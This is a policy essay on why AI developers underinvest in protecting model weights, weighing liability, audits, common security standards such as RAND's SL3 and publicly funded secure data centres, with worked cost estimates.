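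Commercial incentives to protect a model are weakest when its developer withholds it for safety. Moonshot, for example, limited the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said this ability was "by design, below what our pipeline can produce", according to thezvi. Moonshot therefore knows how to make a more dangerous model than the one it released, and may have trained one. If it doesn't sell that model, a theft would cost it little revenue but might seriously harm the public. The problem is less severe for a closed developer that withholds its most dangerous model from sale, because it still has a reputation to protect and may use the model in its own research.

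### Liability, audits and common standards

The simplest remedy is to make developers pay for the harm. If the developer in the example had to compensate everyone for the full $9 billion, it would choose to spend $131 million without a regulator telling it how. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* finds that shifting the cost of attacks from clients to companies corrects the companies' underinvestment, and that a compulsory spending minimum works equally well.

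Stolen weights are a harder case because victims may never learn which model a criminal used. Suppose they could prove it only one time in ten. The developer would then expect to pay $0.9 billion in compensation on top of its own loss of $1 billion, and its best spending would be:

√(0.2 × 190) − 1 ≈ 5.16 units, or about $52 million.

That is better than $35 million but far below $131 million. The threat of compensation also works poorly on a small company that would go bankrupt long before paying $9 billion. Amodei wants liability as well as rules. The Greek news site Infocom reports that he would keep companies liable for harm even when they complied with the new safety laws he proposes.

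Audits address a different weakness, which is that customers and investors can't see how secure a company is. If an auditor reported that one developer met RAND's SL3 and another did not, the first could advertise the result. The evaluators who already work inside Anthropic could similarly confirm when the delayed training run started and what the company had fixed by then. But an audit does not make harm to strangers more expensive for the developer. It helps mainly where customers, insurers or regulators act on the result.

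Common standards are the best answer to the race. If every leading American developer had to reach SL3 before training its next model, meeting that requirement would not make any of them lose ground to the others. Amodei proposes a similar rule, which would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. By thezvi's reading of the S-1, Anthropic does not intend to slow down much further unless its competitors do too.

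Even under an American standard, a delay would shrink the American lead over China. Amodei estimates that the major Chinese developers seldom trail the leading American ones by more than six to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Someone who cares mainly about the lead could still support the standard, because a theft could erase much more of it at once.

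Careful developers also have a commercial reason to want rules for careless ones. Anthropic's S-1 warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring harsh regulation. Each developer is therefore exposed to its rivals' poor security as well as its own, and can do little about its rivals' security alone. The standard should still be based on the harm a stolen model could do to the public, because a standard based on developers' own losses would neglect that harm just as commercial incentives do.

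### Public money for the strongest protection

Liability and standards can't make a company buy protection that doesn't exist yet. Nevo argues that market forces won't produce it, because of the externality and the race between companies. His "Sprint Toward Security Level 5" would have the US government pay to develop the missing tools over two to three years, under the National Security Council and the White House science office.

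The plan covers hardware, software, staff, buildings and day-to-day operations. Government research agencies would pay for chips that resist tampering and for ways to prove that software has no hidden flaws. Other agencies would help companies screen employees, which private employers can't always do thoroughly alone. Government hackers would attack important AI systems every three months, using methods that commercial testers cannot imitate, and companies would have to repair serious weaknesses quickly.

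Nevo would begin the data-centre programme with a feasibility study and then build small prototypes. These could run finished models but not train large new ones. They could also house a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered only after training that it was critical to protect. The aim is what he calls optionality, which means having the tools ready without making every company use them at once. A developer would not have to slow its research until its models became dangerous enough, which would avoid much of the delay.

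One objection to public funding is that taxpayers would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world. A developer with $131 billion in the bank can pay for ordinary security, and it may delay doing so if it expects government help. Public money is easier to justify for research that every developer can use, and for defences that only intelligence agencies know how to test. The government could also charge companies rent for using its secure data centres, so that they pay for at least the security that protects their own profits.

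The full data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is much harder to justify. In the example, the expected loss is $2 billion, so spending $30 billion to prevent it would not make sense. The spending would be worthwhile only if a theft by a hostile state could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or if the buildings would protect many dangerous models over many years. Nevo thinks AI may become that important to national security. A feasibility study and a prototype would cost far less and show whether the full data centres are likely to provide real protection, so they are worth funding even for someone who doubts his forecast.

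### Evidence about incentives

A regulator could ask each leading developer for its yearly spending on protecting weights since 2023, separate from its spending on office security and alignment. The case that commercial incentives produce enough security would be strong if this spending rose steadily with the value of the models, but not if it rose mainly in the months after public incidents. Staff numbers would be a useful check, because companies can easily relabel existing costs as security.

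Records of rejected proposals would be even better evidence of motives. A company's security team knows which measures it asked for, what they would have cost, and why managers refused. If managers often refused measures because they would slow research, that would support DePue's account and strengthen the case for common standards. If they mostly refused measures useful only against foreign states, that would suggest that the externality is the problem instead and that liability or public funding would be the better remedy.

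RAND's 262 controls for SL3, published in August 2026, also allow a fairly clean test of commercial incentives, because a company could introduce them within a year and no American law yet requires them. By August 2027, independent auditors could check which developers had adopted them, and whether those were the developers with the most valuable models or the ones that had recently been embarrassed.
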